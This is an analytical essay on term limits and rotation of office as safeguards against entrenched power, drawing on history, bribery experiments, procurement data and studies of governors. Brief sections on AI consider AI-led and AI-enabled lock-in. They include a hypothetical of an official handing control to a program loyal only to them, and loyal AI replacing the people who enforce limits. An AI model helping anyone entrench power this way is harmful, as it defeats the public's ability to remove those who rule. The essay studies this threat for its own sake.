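# Rotation of authority as a safeguard against entrenched power in the age of AI

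## What entrenchment is, and how rotation is supposed to prevent it

Rotation of authority requires a position of power to change hands after a set time, however well its holder has performed. Some ancient Greek city-states limited certain officials to a tenth of a year in office (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, 2011), and since 1951 the US Constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Modern constitutions use rotation mainly to stop officeholders from staying in power indefinitely.

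Rotation may no longer be able to prevent entrenchment in the age of AI. A few governments and firms have given AI systems formal roles in their decisions, and software does not retire or die. The people who control the most capable systems may also keep much of their power after they leave their posts.

### Entrenchment, long tenure, capture and lock-in

Entrenchment occurs when the holders of power can no longer be removed by the means that should remove them, such as an election, a parliament's vote of no confidence or a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. Scholars often use the word more broadly. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) applies it to the ways incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from normal democratic change, and *Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019) applies it to any change that opponents will find difficult to undo. Rotation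 addresses only part of this broader meaning. A term limit, for example, removes a president but leaves in place a pension law passed during that presidency.

Levinson and Sachs also separate formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which gets a similar result through the substance of policy. A government that weakens the unions which fund its opponents has touched no election rule. So a legal right to remove somebody proves little. Thomas Jefferson, in a letter *To James Madison* of 20 December 1787, gave the example of the king of Poland, who was "removeable every day by the Diet, yet he is never removed". (The Diet was Poland's parliament.)

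A ruler may stay in power for a long time because people can't remove them or because people don't want to. From outside, the two cases look the same until enough people want the ruler gone. Franklin D. Roosevelt won four presidential elections, but he was not entrenched, because voters could have removed him at any of the last three.

Whether a dominant party is entrenched or merely popular depends on what it has done to electoral competition. Kouroutakis, in *The Rotation of Power in Constitutional Democracies*, borrows a test from antitrust law. A company may win a dominant market share but may not use it to keep competitors out, and likewise a party may enjoy wide support but may not use its dominance to shut out future competition. Kouroutakis describes two kinds of abuse. In the first, incumbents bend the rules of the contest, for instance by altering the electoral system or capturing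 oversight bodies. In the second, rival parties collude, as when a grand coalition rewrites the electoral threshold to exclude challengers. Under collusion, the top office can keep changing hands between the same parties while the system stays closed to everyone else, so turnover in office is as poor a measure of entrenchment as length of tenure.

Capture is the use of an office for private ends, by its holder or by outsiders who have won the holder over. It can exist without entrenchment. If an inspector takes a bribe in his first week, outsiders have captured the office, but his superiors can still dismiss him. Entrenchment can also exist without capture, as with an honest king whom no one can depose. In practice each makes the other more likely, because a captured office yields money and favours that help its holder stay, and a holder who cannot lose the job has less reason to fear discovery.

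Lock-in is a state in which who rules, or by what values, is very likely to stay fixed for a very long time. This wording follows Lukas Finnveden, who wrote a 2022 study of the subject with co-authors. Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, bases its own definition on his. The group's definition is neutral enough to include the Great Wall of China, and it doesn't specify how long "long" is. Entrenchment concerns whether a mechanism for removing those in power works now, while lock-in is a forecast. A dictator who disabled every election and then died without an heir was entrenched but left no lock-in. A council could rotate out all its members every year and still be part of a lock-in if each new member had to apply values that nobody could revise.

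Some writers treat the two ideas as one. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use "structural entrenchment" for a self-reinforcing order that no one can meaningfully contest or reverse, and note that others often call this lock-in.

### Term limits, rotation between posts, and lot

A term limit caps how long or how often one person may hold an office. A consecutive limit lets someone who has reached it return after a break, while a lifetime limit does not. The *Articles of Confederation*, the first constitution of the United States, set a consecutive limit by letting a delegate sit in Congress for no more than three years in any six. Athens set a lifetime limit of two years for citizens serving on its governing council.

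Term limits do nearly the opposite job of fixed terms. As Ginsburg and colleagues explain, a fixed term shields a president from swings of opinion for a few years, so that a policy that hurts at first has time to show benefits, and voters then decide whether to renew the mandate. A limit on the number of terms matters only when voters would have renewed it, because an unpopular president would lose anyway. Ginsburg and colleagues therefore class term limits as a precommitment, in which a polity decides in advance to give up some leaders it will want to keep because it expects that by then it will no longer judge a long-serving incumbent clearly.

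Compulsory rotation moves officials to new posts while keeping them in the service. Foreign ministries, for example, commonly send their diplomats to a new country every few years. The diplomats keep their careers and the ministry keeps their experience, but they have to build new local ties in each country.

Selection by lot, or sortition, fills a role by random draw from a pool of eligible people. The Articles of Confederation used it for judges in disputes between states. If the states could not agree on a court, Congress named three people from each state in the union, and the parties took turns striking names until thirteen remained. Congress then drew seven to nine of those by lot, and any five of them could hear the case. Striking names let each side remove the people it most distrusted, and the draw kept both the parties and Congress from choosing which of the remaining thirteen would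 serve. A draw alone doesn't ensure rotation, since a judge could be chosen by lot for life, but combined with a short term it prevents anyone from controlling the succession.

Elections, separation of powers and sunset clauses also restrain officeholders, but in different ways. Unlike an election, rotation removes officeholders even if voters want to keep them. The Articles combined both kinds of rule. Each state appointed its delegates annually and could recall them at any time, but even delegates it wanted to keep could serve only three years in any six. Separation of powers limits what officeholders can do while in office. For example, the US president may veto a bill, and Congress may override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a fixed date, whoever is in office. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticism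 of the government, expired under such a clause on 3 March 1801. Kouroutakis values both rotation and sunset clauses on emergency powers because they keep authority temporary.

### From Aristotle to the 22nd Amendment

The oldest argument for rotation was more about fairness than about preventing tyranny. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle reports that democrats base their state on liberty, and that one principle of liberty is for all citizens to rule and be ruled in turn. Democrats therefore keep terms short, fill offices by lot, and let no one hold the same office twice, or only rarely. They exempt offices that require experience and skill from the lot, and military offices from the limit on repeated service. Aristotle also recommends the practice of Tarentum, a Greek city in southern Italy, which filled some offices by vote so that they would be better run,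 and others by lot so that the people could take part.

No large country can give every citizen a turn in office. Ginsburg and colleagues trace how, as states grew, the rationale for rotation shifted from self-government to preventing tyranny and protecting electoral competition. The Articles of Confederation, which Congress adopted in 1777, belong to this later tradition. Besides the cap on delegates' service, they allowed no one to preside over Congress for more than one year in any three.

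The Constitution that replaced the Articles dropped all of this and set no limit on how many terms a president could serve. The delegates who drafted it in Philadelphia in 1787 had started from a plan that barred the president from a second term, and until close to the end they intended a single seven-year term. Many of them feared that a president who hoped for re-election would curry favour with Congress.

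Jefferson, reading the draft in Paris, told Madison that he greatly disliked the abandonment of rotation, especially for the president. He expected voters to re-elect a sitting president every time, which would make him "an officer for life". He argued that if a president could serve for decades, foreign powers would spend money and arms to put a friend in the office, and a president who lost by one or two votes would allege fraud and refuse to leave. Frequent changes would make elections "uninteresting" and so keep them peaceful. Ginsburg and colleagues similarly argue that when rivals know the office will become vacant, they have a reason to wait their turn instead of using unconstitutional means, and that people who want to rule for life are discouraged from running at all. Rotation can have these effects before anyone has left office, but only if everyone believes that the incumbent will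 leave.

Jefferson's forecast failed early. John Adams lost the election of 1800, to Jefferson himself, and in 1828 Andrew Jackson beat another sitting president.

Jackson extended the idea from the presidency to the civil service. In his *First Message to Congress* (1829), he argued that people who hold office for long grow indifferent to the public interest and come to treat the post as a kind of property. He held that public duties were, or could be made, so simple that any intelligent person could learn them, and concluded that "more is lost by the long continuance of men in office" than is gained from their experience. He asked Congress to extend the law that limited many appointments to four years. He reasoned that removing an official did him no wrong, because nobody had a right to an office. In the fuller text at the Miller Center, he also concedes that the people have a right to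 complain when a bad officer replaces a good one.

Rotation in the civil service also strengthened the party that made the appointments, which the message did not mention. Jackson's *First Inaugural Address*, nine months earlier, had promised to correct abuses of federal patronage, the power to hand out government jobs. But every removal created a vacancy, and Jackson and his allies filled the vacancies largely with their own supporters, a practice critics called the spoils system. Jackson also proposed a single presidential term of four or six years, but Congress did not act on the proposal, and he served two terms.

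The Constitution originally set no limit on presidential terms, but custom did. George Washington retired after two terms, and for about 150 years no successor served more. According to the Reagan Library, Ulysses Grant and Woodrow Wilson both wanted a third term but their parties declined to nominate them, and Theodore Roosevelt ran for one in 1912 and lost. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom by winning a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1946, and the following March Congress sent the states the 22nd Amendment amid fears of a dictatorship "which lasted a lifetime", according to the National Archives' page on *The 22nd Amendment*. The states ratified it in February 1951.

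The amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, or more than once for anyone who has served over two years of someone else's term. It exempted the president then in office. Because it limits elections and not years of service, lawyers still disagree about whether a former two-term president could return through the vice-presidency. Donald Trump wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner in July 2026, and Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reported in August that he was leaving the possibility of a third term open while calling the law against it "very strong". Before the November midterm elections, he said he would like to run again but the amendment prevents it, according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*.

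### The argument in five premises

Together, these writers and lawmakers argue that forcing an office to change hands makes entrenchment less likely, and that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Their argument needs five premises.

1. **Power over an office grows with time in it.** Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that people grow used to obeying a long-serving ruler and the ruler to commanding them. (He changed his mind once he held office.) Ginsburg and colleagues list more prosaic advantages, such as control of the agenda, media coverage, and strong challengers who stay out of the race. They also allow that voters may simply know more about the incumbent, in which case part of the advantage is harmless.
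2. **The loss of competence and accountability is smaller than the gain.** The *competence effect* is the better performance of officeholders who have survived an election and gained experience. The *accountability effect* is the better performance of those who can still win re-election, compared with those who cannot. Rotation sacrifices some of both. Jackson thought the sacrifice small because the work was simple; Alexander Hamilton, who opposed limits on the presidency, worried about losing the one person the country needed in an emergency.
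3. **The power sits with the person who leaves, not with others who stay.** If it sits with a party, a permanent staff or a lobby, removing the officeholder barely disturbs it.
4. **The successor is independent of the predecessor.** A successor whom the departed officeholder continues to control is a *faithful agent*. When Vladimir Putin moved from the Russian presidency to the prime minister's office in 2008, he took much of the power with him.
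5. **Those bound by the rule obey it.** Hamilton predicted that a president at the end of a last permitted term would use a war as an excuse to stay. Ginsburg and colleagues found that leaders in consolidated democracies mostly do leave on time, though many elsewhere have rewritten their constitutions first.

In a hypothetical port city, a harbour master assigns berths to shipping companies. The city council fears that a master who stays for decades will trade berths for favours until no councillor dares to vote for dismissal, so it limits each master to a single four-year term.

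The limit does not reduce corruption if the largest shipping company bribes each new master within a week, since the city then gets a new corrupt master every four years. If the job takes six years to learn, favours decline, but ships collide, and the city loses more than it saves. Or the masters may be honest and quick to learn, but sign whatever they are given by a chief clerk who has run the berth book for twenty years. The clerk then holds the real power, and the limit leaves the clerk in place. A master who does make the decisions could arrange for a nephew to take over, and keep control by telephoning him every morning. The master may also persuade the council, in the fourth year, to remove the limit from the charter.

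In each version, the conclusion can fail even when four of the five premises hold. Most real cases are matters of degree, though. For succession, a useful measure is *carry-over*, the probability that a captured office is still captured when the next holder takes over. If that probability is *c* at every handover, and nobody captures the office afresh, the chance that the original capture survives *n* handovers is *cⁿ*. After three handovers, that chance is about 13 per cent if *c* is 0.5 and 86 per cent if *c* is 0.95. A perfectly faithful agent makes *c* equal to 1, so the original capture survives any number of handovers.

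### When AI holds the office, and when its controller does

AI can enter this argument in two ways. An *AI officeholder* is an AI system that itself makes, or formally takes part in, the decisions of a public or corporate role. An *AI controller* is a person or group able to decide what powerful AI systems do, such as a company head or a head of government. Formation Research similarly distinguishes AI-led lock-in, in which AI systems are in charge, from AI-enabled lock-in, in which people use AI to stay in charge. The two distinctions match only loosely, because an AI officeholder need not be in charge of anything or want to stay. It may remain in its role because the people around it have forgotten how to do the work, a danger that Stead and Hobbs list separately as technological dependency.

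It is unclear what would count as replacing an AI officeholder. A new harbour master is a different person with different friends, but a new version of a program that assigns berths may come from the same company, with much the same training and flaws. The new version's independence therefore has to be shown, whereas with people it is a reasonable first assumption. The idea that power grows with time in office also needs restating, because an AI system may have no ambitions and no memory of the previous year.

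An AI controller is a human being, so a term limit can apply in the ordinary way, but it might no longer be effective. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, any of whom might turn against them. Loyal AI systems could take over much of these people's work. A leader who no longer needs them has less reason to obey a limit that only they could enforce.

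The two cases can also combine. Before the four years are up, the harbour master could hand the berth book to a program that takes instructions only from the master, and then retire on schedule.

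## Whether time in office breeds capture

Long tenure could lead to capture, entrenchment or both. Researchers have tested the link to capture more directly, using laboratory bribery games and procurement records from Italian towns.

### Why bribery works better between acquaintances

Courts will not enforce a bribe, so an official who has taken the money can ignore the favour she promised. She has a reason to keep her word only if more money will follow, so she and the briber must expect to deal with each other again. They can expect this if she stays in the same post for years.

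In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation of staff in sensitive posts for this reason. Some customs services also move officers between offices at set intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea on students at the University of Bonn. Each round paired a "firm" with an "official", and the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, if it paid a fee of two talers. If she accepted, the experimenter tripled the sum, and she then chose between two decisions. The honest decision paid each of them 36 talers. The corrupt one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the other 16 people in the session three talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

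Suppose the firm offers six talers. The official receives 18, and if she then makes the corrupt decision, both players end the round with 48, which is 12 more than they would have had without the bribe. But once she has the money, the honest decision pays her six talers more than the corrupt one. If she will never meet this firm again, she does best to keep the bribe and decide honestly, and a firm that foresees this offers nothing. If they will meet again, and the firm stops bribing her once she has cheated it, cheating gains her six talers once and loses her 12 in every later round. Leaving aside the small risk of discovery, she then earns at least as much by keeping her side of the deal whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three.

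Abbink's participants played 30 rounds with randomly drawn partners, and he compared the results with those from earlier sessions in which pairs stayed fixed. Average offers were 2.93 talers in fixed pairs and 1.65 under rotation. The share of rounds that ended in the corrupt decision was 43.3 per cent in fixed pairs and 14.3 per cent under rotation. Rotation discouraged firms from offering bribes and made officials who received an offer less likely to return the favour.

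Later experiments agree more on how rotation affects officials than on how it affects firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to repaying bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries were more likely to take a bribe and give nothing in return when the briber was a stranger.

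Rotation did not end bribery in Abbink's game, and he pointed out that cities have bribed International Olympic Committee members whom they would deal with only once. The rotation in his game was also much stronger than any real one, because partners changed every round and could not recognise each other. A customs officer who moves every three years has plenty of time to get to know the local importers. Abbink varied how long pairs stayed together, not how long officials had served, so his result supports moving officials to new posts as much as dismissing them.

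### Italian mayors and their contractors

Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, looked for similar effects in real contracts, using data on 28,058 public works auctions that Italian municipalities held between 2000 and 2005. A municipal engineer set a maximum price for each job and firms bid a percentage discount off that price, so a smaller winning discount meant the municipality paid more for the work.

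Coviello and Gagliarducci compared towns where the incumbent mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the incumbent narrowly lost to a newcomer. A simple comparison of long-serving and new mayors would mislead, because steering contracts to friends may itself affect how long a mayor stays in office. The friends may help the mayor win again, or voters may notice and remove the mayor sooner.

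The second comparison used a reform of March 1993, which limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. Mayors first elected just before the reform could therefore serve one more term than mayors first elected just after it.

| Effect of one more term in office | Close elections | 1993 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | −11.5% | −16.7% |
| Winning discount | −5.7% | −9.9% |
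| Largest share of contracts going to one firm | +25.6% | +36.7% |
| Chance that the winner is a local firm | +5% | no clear effect |

These changes are relative, so if the most successful firm in a town had been winning 25 per cent of contracts, a rise of 25.6 per cent would take it to about 31 per cent.

Another term added only about €3,426, or 0.6 per cent, to the cost of an average €540,000 job, according to the close-election estimate. The evidence suggests that experienced mayors were not paying more to get better builders. Works finished about a month later with each additional term, and towns with longer-serving mayors also paid more for standard goods and services, where quality varies less.

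The close-election comparison has a weakness. Almost none of its second-term mayors could run again (22 of 1,553), while the first-term mayors could, so it can barely separate the effect of long service from the effect of having no re-election to win. The reform comparison does better, because it mainly sets second-term mayors against third-term mayors, most of whom were in their last permitted term. In the full sample, moreover, auctions under mayors who could not run again drew about 10 per cent more bidders, so the lack of a next election probably doesn't explain the result. (Other studies have found more corruption among mayors in their last term.)

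Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence of misconduct, but they favor collusion as the explanation, and it fits the pattern of fewer bidders, higher prices and repeat winners. But contractors may also get to know officials other than the mayor. With each extra term, the share of auctions run by a single municipal manager also rose by about a fifth. New mayors tend to replace that manager, so the study can't establish whether firms had a relationship with the mayor or the manager.

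### How captured years add up

Coviello and Gagliarducci also present a simple model of collusion. In each term, a corruptible mayor meets a randomly chosen contractor, who may also be corruptible. The longer the mayor serves, the more likely the mayor is to have met a corruptible contractor, even though nobody's character has changed.

A simpler model in the same spirit illustrates how much the length of a term could matter. Suppose that capture strikes at a constant rate of λ per year and lasts until the holder leaves. The probability that an outsider has captured the office by year *t* is then 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over a term of *T* years gives the share of the term that the office spends captured:

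captured share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

| Rate of capture | 4-year term | 8-year term | 20-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.02 (once in 50 years on average) | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| λ = 0.1 (once in 10 years) | 18% | 31% | 57% |
| λ = 0.5 (once in 2 years) | 57% | 75% | 90% |

When λ*T* is small, the captured share is close to λ*T*/2, so halving the term roughly halves that share. When capture is very fast, rotation hardly helps. The shipping company that bribes every new harbour master within a week corresponds to a λ of about 52, and it would control the office more than 99 per cent of the time even with four-year terms.

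In this model, an office holder is no easier to capture in year 20 than in year one. Long tenure does harm only because capture lasts once it happens. Rotation could therefore be worthwhile even if power did not grow with time in office.

The calculation assumes that every official starts out uncaptured, even if the predecessor was captured. It also assumes that nobody detects a captured official or votes her out, and that each captured year does equal harm. Finally, it assumes that the rate of capture is the same for all officials and term lengths, which is also doubtful. A short term might lower the rate, because outsiders gain less from winning over somebody who will soon leave office.

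Differences between officials can even reverse the result. Suppose half of them are incorruptible and the other half become captured at a rate of 0.2 a year. An official who is still honest after eight years then has an 83 per cent chance of being incorruptible, compared with 50 per cent for a newcomer. Replacing her would be a mistake if her employers knew she was honest, but a rule that removes everyone makes more sense when they can't tell.

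The Italian data can't supply a value for λ, since they record prices and winning firms, and not which mayors colluded.

### J. Edgar Hoover and the power of files

Bribery explains why an official might serve outsiders, but not why her superiors don't dismiss her. One possible reason is that she knows too much about them. The standard example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI, the US agency for criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, from May 1924 until his death in May 1972.

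Hoover served under eight presidents without a fixed term to protect him. An attorney general had appointed him, and his superiors could have removed him at any time. Over his decades in office he accumulated what Kent, Hennessey and Kahn, in *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* (2017), call "secrets and political chits" (favours he could call in). Both grow with tenure, and a director who has investigated public figures for 30 years may hold a file on a new president that predates the president's career in national politics.

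According to The New Yorker (2022), Richard Nixon set out one morning in the autumn of 1971 to fire FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. In a White House recording from that October, Nixon Library's *Conversation No. 587-3*, Attorney General John Mitchell told Nixon that an official's safe held the logs of wiretaps on journalists and on national security adviser Henry Kissinger's staff. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman added that the White House had all the FBI's copies, and Mitchell said Hoover was "tearing the place up".

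The wiretaps were an improper favour to the White House, and they also gave Hoover evidence against Nixon. Nixon kept him in his job, and in another recording, which the Nixon Library has transcribed, worried that Hoover was "a man who will pull down the temple with him, including me", though he doubted that Hoover would want to.

The recordings show that the president was afraid of what his subordinate might do, but not that this fear kept Hoover in office, let alone for 48 years. Beverly Gage, a Yale historian who wrote the biography *G-Man*, accepts that Hoover was skilled at blackmail and intimidation but argues that he could not have lasted "without support from both above and below". The Washington Times reviewer who quotes this passage (2022) finds her too dismissive of the secret files. According to The New Republic's review, *J. Edgar Hoover's Long Shadow*, Gage demolishes the blackmail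 theory, and Hoover survived by carrying out the wishes of more powerful men. Gage also told WBUR in *Understanding J. Edgar Hoover's America* (2022) that he was more popular than most people now remember.

If Gage is right, Hoover was for most of his career like Franklin Roosevelt, kept in office by people who could have removed him. By 1971 he looked more like Jefferson's king of Poland. Earlier presidents had kept him because they were satisfied with him, and that gave him time to build up the files and favours that a later president had to fear.

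In 1976 Congress limited each FBI director to a single ten-year term. In the illustrative model with λ at 0.1, the captured share is 79 per cent for a 48-year tenure and 37 per cent for a ten-year one. But the files stay with the FBI when a director leaves, so the limit does not stop a dishonest successor from using them.

Congress also worried that the president could capture the FBI director. Kent and colleagues describe how Nixon's acting director, L. Patrick Gray, briefed the White House daily on the FBI's Watergate investigation and destroyed relevant documents. A short, renewable term would have made such loyalty more likely, because a director who wants reappointment has to please the president. Congress considered a four-year term, renewable once, but settled on a single ten-year term, which is longer than two presidential terms.

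The law effectively limited how long directors could serve but did little to protect them from early removal. Presidents could still dismiss them, and by 2017 had dismissed two, William Sessions in 1993 and James Comey in 2017. Congress has extended the limit once, in 2011, when Barack Obama asked it to let Robert Mueller stay for two more years. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Extend the Term of the Incumbent Director* (2011) called this a "one-time exception" and cited the terrorist threat and the need for continuity.

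### Why voters keep incumbents who exploit them

To stay in office, elected officials need votes as well as superiors who fear them. *Term Limits and Bargaining Power in Electoral Competition* (Gieczewski, 2021) explains how a politician could exploit voters and still win their votes, even when they know exactly what she is doing.

In his model, every candidate has a fixed ability that everyone can see, and commits to a policy before each election. Voters like ability and dislike policies far from what they want. This distance can also stand for corruption. An incumbent who is abler than her opponent can move from the voters' favourite policy towards her own until voters are indifferent between the two candidates. The more voters would lose by choosing the opponent, the further she can go.

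Without term limits, voters could lose a great deal by rejecting the abler candidate. A weak challenger who wins becomes the next incumbent and may hold the party's nomination for years, so a bad choice today also worsens the choice in later elections. Under a one-term limit, the next election is open whoever wins this one, so only one term of better or worse government is at stake. Voters then lose less by rejecting the abler candidate, so she has to offer them more.

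Gieczewski proves that a one-term limit is best for voters when politicians usually want different policies from theirs. No limit is best when politicians usually want the same policies as voters, because a limit then only removes talented politicians from office.

He then lets challengers decide whether to run. Fewer run against a strong incumbent, which leaves her freer to exploit voters and strengthens the case for term limits. But limits make office less valuable, and if campaigning is expensive enough, able people may not run.

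The incumbent's bargaining power in this model comes from her ability and from the years that she or her opponent might still serve. Years already served don't add to it, so Gieczewski's case for term limits doesn't depend on power growing with time in office. *Term Limits* (Fowler 2024), a guide to the research that is mostly critical of limits, describes a situation in which past years do matter. A corrupt legislator with seniority may chair an important committee and bring public money to her district. Her voters might prefer someone honest, but a newcomer would bring home less, so each district keeps its own senior member even if all the districts would be better off starting afresh.

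There is good evidence that incumbents deter strong opponents. Gieczewski cites an estimate by Ban, Llaudet and Snyder that 30 to 40 per cent of the incumbency advantage in US state legislatures comes from deterring experienced challengers. In the US Senate, incumbents seeking re-election have won almost 80 per cent of the time since 1914. *Why Do Incumbent Senators Win?*, by Gowrisankaran, Mitchell and Moro, found that they face weaker challengers than candidates for open seats do. But the paper also estimated that tenure itself had a negative or small effect, so senators do not seem to become harder to beat simply by serving longer.

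Fowler's estimates suggest that most incumbents in the United States would do well without help from their office. He attributes 64 per cent of their electoral success to party, 12 per cent to other qualities of the candidate, and 24 per cent to the benefits of holding office. A Republican's repeated wins in a heavily Republican district, for instance, mostly show that the district prefers Republicans. High re-election rates are therefore poor evidence of entrenchment, and a term limit would often replace one member of the dominant party with another.

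The breakdown explains why incumbents win but is much less useful for judging capture, which depends on whom they serve in office. A legislator whose party keeps her seat safe can still sell favours, perhaps more comfortably than one in a close race. The 24 per cent is also an average for everyone in office, so it doesn't show whether the advantage is larger in the twentieth year than in the second. It covers officials who face regular, competitive elections, which Hoover never did.

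### What happens when voters remove an incumbent

If governments get worse the longer they hold power, countries should do better after a change of government. Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, tested this on 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018. Like Coviello and Gagliarducci, they compared elections the incumbent narrowly lost with elections the incumbent narrowly won.

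In the four years after an incumbent's defeat, countries did 0.28 standard deviations better on an index that combines the economy, human development and democracy. Inflation and trade improved most, while the effect on growth in income per person was close to zero. Part of the gain seems to come from new policies, since turnovers lowered inflation and unemployment mainly where each had been high.

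Perceived corruption also fell, by between 0.16 and 0.44 standard deviations depending on the measure. The experts' ratings improved gradually, whereas they should have jumped at once if experts simply thought better of a country whose voters had just thrown out the government. Marx and colleagues also used an index of actual corruption incidents, which improved by 0.12 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

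This study defines a turnover as an electoral defeat for the incumbent candidate or party, which differs from the change a term limit produces. When Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac as president of France in 2007, Marx and colleagues did not count a turnover because both men belonged to the same party. They also found almost the same benefit whether the defeated candidate was the sitting leader or someone else from the leader's side. Replacing the party may therefore matter more than replacing the person, and a term limit guarantees only a new person.

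Marx and colleagues also checked whether the benefits of turnover depended on how long the incumbent had been in power. The estimated benefits tended to be larger when the previous turnover was recent, the opposite of what would be expected if capture builds up over the years. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two groups of elections may differ in other respects. Marx and colleagues still list a "general erosion of power" after many years in office among the likely reasons for their results, but this comparison does not support that explanation.

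## What rotation costs in competence and accountability

The case for rotation depends on the losses in competence and accountability being smaller than the gain. Most estimates of these losses come from studies of US governors, because states have had different term limits and changed them at different times.

### A governor with one term or two

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose use a simple model in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* to separate the two losses. A governor is either competent or incompetent, and only she knows which. In each term she chooses high or low effort, and high effort means giving up something, such as leisure or the favours she could have sold. An incompetent governor always fails, while a competent one always succeeds with high effort and sometimes succeeds with low effort. Voters see whether she succeeded, but not her effort or competence.

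Suppose that half of all candidates are competent, and that a competent governor who coasts succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Under a one-term limit, no governor can win re-election, so none works hard. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent.

Under a two-term limit, voters re-elect a governor only if she succeeded in her first term, because only competent governors ever succeed. Hard work raises a competent governor's chance of re-election from 60 to 100 per cent. She will therefore work hard if avoiding the effort is worth less to her than 40 per cent of the value of a second term, discounted for the wait. First-term governors as a group then succeed 50 per cent of the time. Second-term governors stop working hard, but they succeed 60 per cent of the time because voters have already removed the incompetent ones.

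| Governor | Chance she is competent | Effort if competent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only term, one-term limit | 50% | low | 30% |
| First term, two-term limit | 50% | high | 50% |
| Second term, two-term limit | 100% | low | 60% |
| Second term, no limit | 100% | high | 100% |

The accountability effect is the 20-point difference between the top two rows, where governors are equally likely to be competent but only those in one row can run again. The competence effect is the 30-point difference between a governor's only term under a one-term limit and a second term under a two-term limit. Neither governor can run again, but the second-term governor has won reelection.

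The hope of re-election improves governors' performance by 20 points, but a researcher who looked only at states with two-term limits could miss this. Governors there do better in their last term (60 per cent) than in their first (50 per cent) because the competence effect outweighs the loss of that incentive.

The result depends on the numbers. If hard work were too burdensome, first-term governors would coast under either limit and the accountability effect would vanish, while the competence effect would still be 30 points. The result also requires voters to prefer a proven governor who will coast to an unknown one who will work hard. Here they do, because the proven governor would succeed 60 per cent of the time and the newcomer 50 per cent. If coasting succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, voters would always choose the newcomer, and no governor would win a second term.

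The full model includes a chance, set to zero in the table, that a competent governor stops being effective. This chance shrinks as she gains experience, so the competence effect comes both from elections weeding out incompetent governors and from the remaining governors learning on the job. Alt and colleagues could not separate the two in their data, since governors must win re-election to become experienced.

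### What happened in the American states

Fourteen states, many of them in the South, replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit between 1965 and 1992. Alt and colleagues used records from 1950 to 2000 to compare three kinds of governor in these states, after adjusting for income, population, party control and each state's own trend. They used governors in their only permitted term as the baseline.

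| Difference from a governor in her only permitted term | First term, can run again (accountability) | Second term, cannot run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | −5% | −4% |
| State taxes per person | −4% | −3% |
| Cost of borrowing (percentage points) | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Annual economic growth (percentage points) | +0.66 | +0.45 (could be chance) |

The two effects are about the same size. The estimated effect of accountability on growth is large, about a quarter of these states' average growth rate. Lower spending counts as good performance in this research because voters tend to punish governors who raise spending, but Fowler objects that whether lower spending is good depends on one's politics. Growth and borrowing costs are better measures of performance.

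Letting governors serve longer might attract better candidates, which would inflate the competence effect. Governors had a little under two more years of political experience after the rule changed, but that difference could be due to chance. States might also have changed the rule to keep a governor they liked. When Alt and colleagues excluded the governors in office at the time of the change, the tax estimates barely changed and the others grew.

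Their results also explain an older puzzle. In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (1995), Besley and Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending responded to a binding term limit when a Democrat was in office. When they extended the data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded, and they suspected they had left something out.

Alt and colleagues argue that the missing factor was competence. Besley and Case had grouped together all governors who could not run again. In the early decades, most of that group were in their only term, and they spent about 5 per cent more than first-term governors who could run again. Later, more of the group were in a second term, and second-term governors spent less than 1 per cent more. The average gap shrank because the group now contained more governors who had survived an election, even though governors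 in their last term still had less reason to work hard.

A two-term limit also has drawbacks. Alt and colleagues compared states that had one throughout the study period with states that had no limit. Taxes were about 3 per cent higher under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could, and state borrowing costs were 0.12 percentage points higher. The differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

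Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, found that incentives matter more than selection. They studied 93 governors under two-term limits and measured performance by approval ratings. Their model assumed that some governors always work hard while the rest do so only to win another term. They estimated that 52 per cent always work hard, and that the hope of a second term leads 27 per cent of the others to work hard in their first.

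Aruoba and colleagues calculate that voters are 4.2 per cent better off with a two-term limit than with a one-term limit. About two-thirds of the gain comes from governors working harder and the rest from voters selecting better ones. Selection contributes less than it otherwise would because some governors work hard in their first term, are re-elected by voters who mistake them for the better kind, and then put in less effort.

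Average approval ratings rise by only 2.3 points, from 54.0 to 56.3. Approval is also a questionable measure of capture, as J. Edgar Hoover's popularity suggests.

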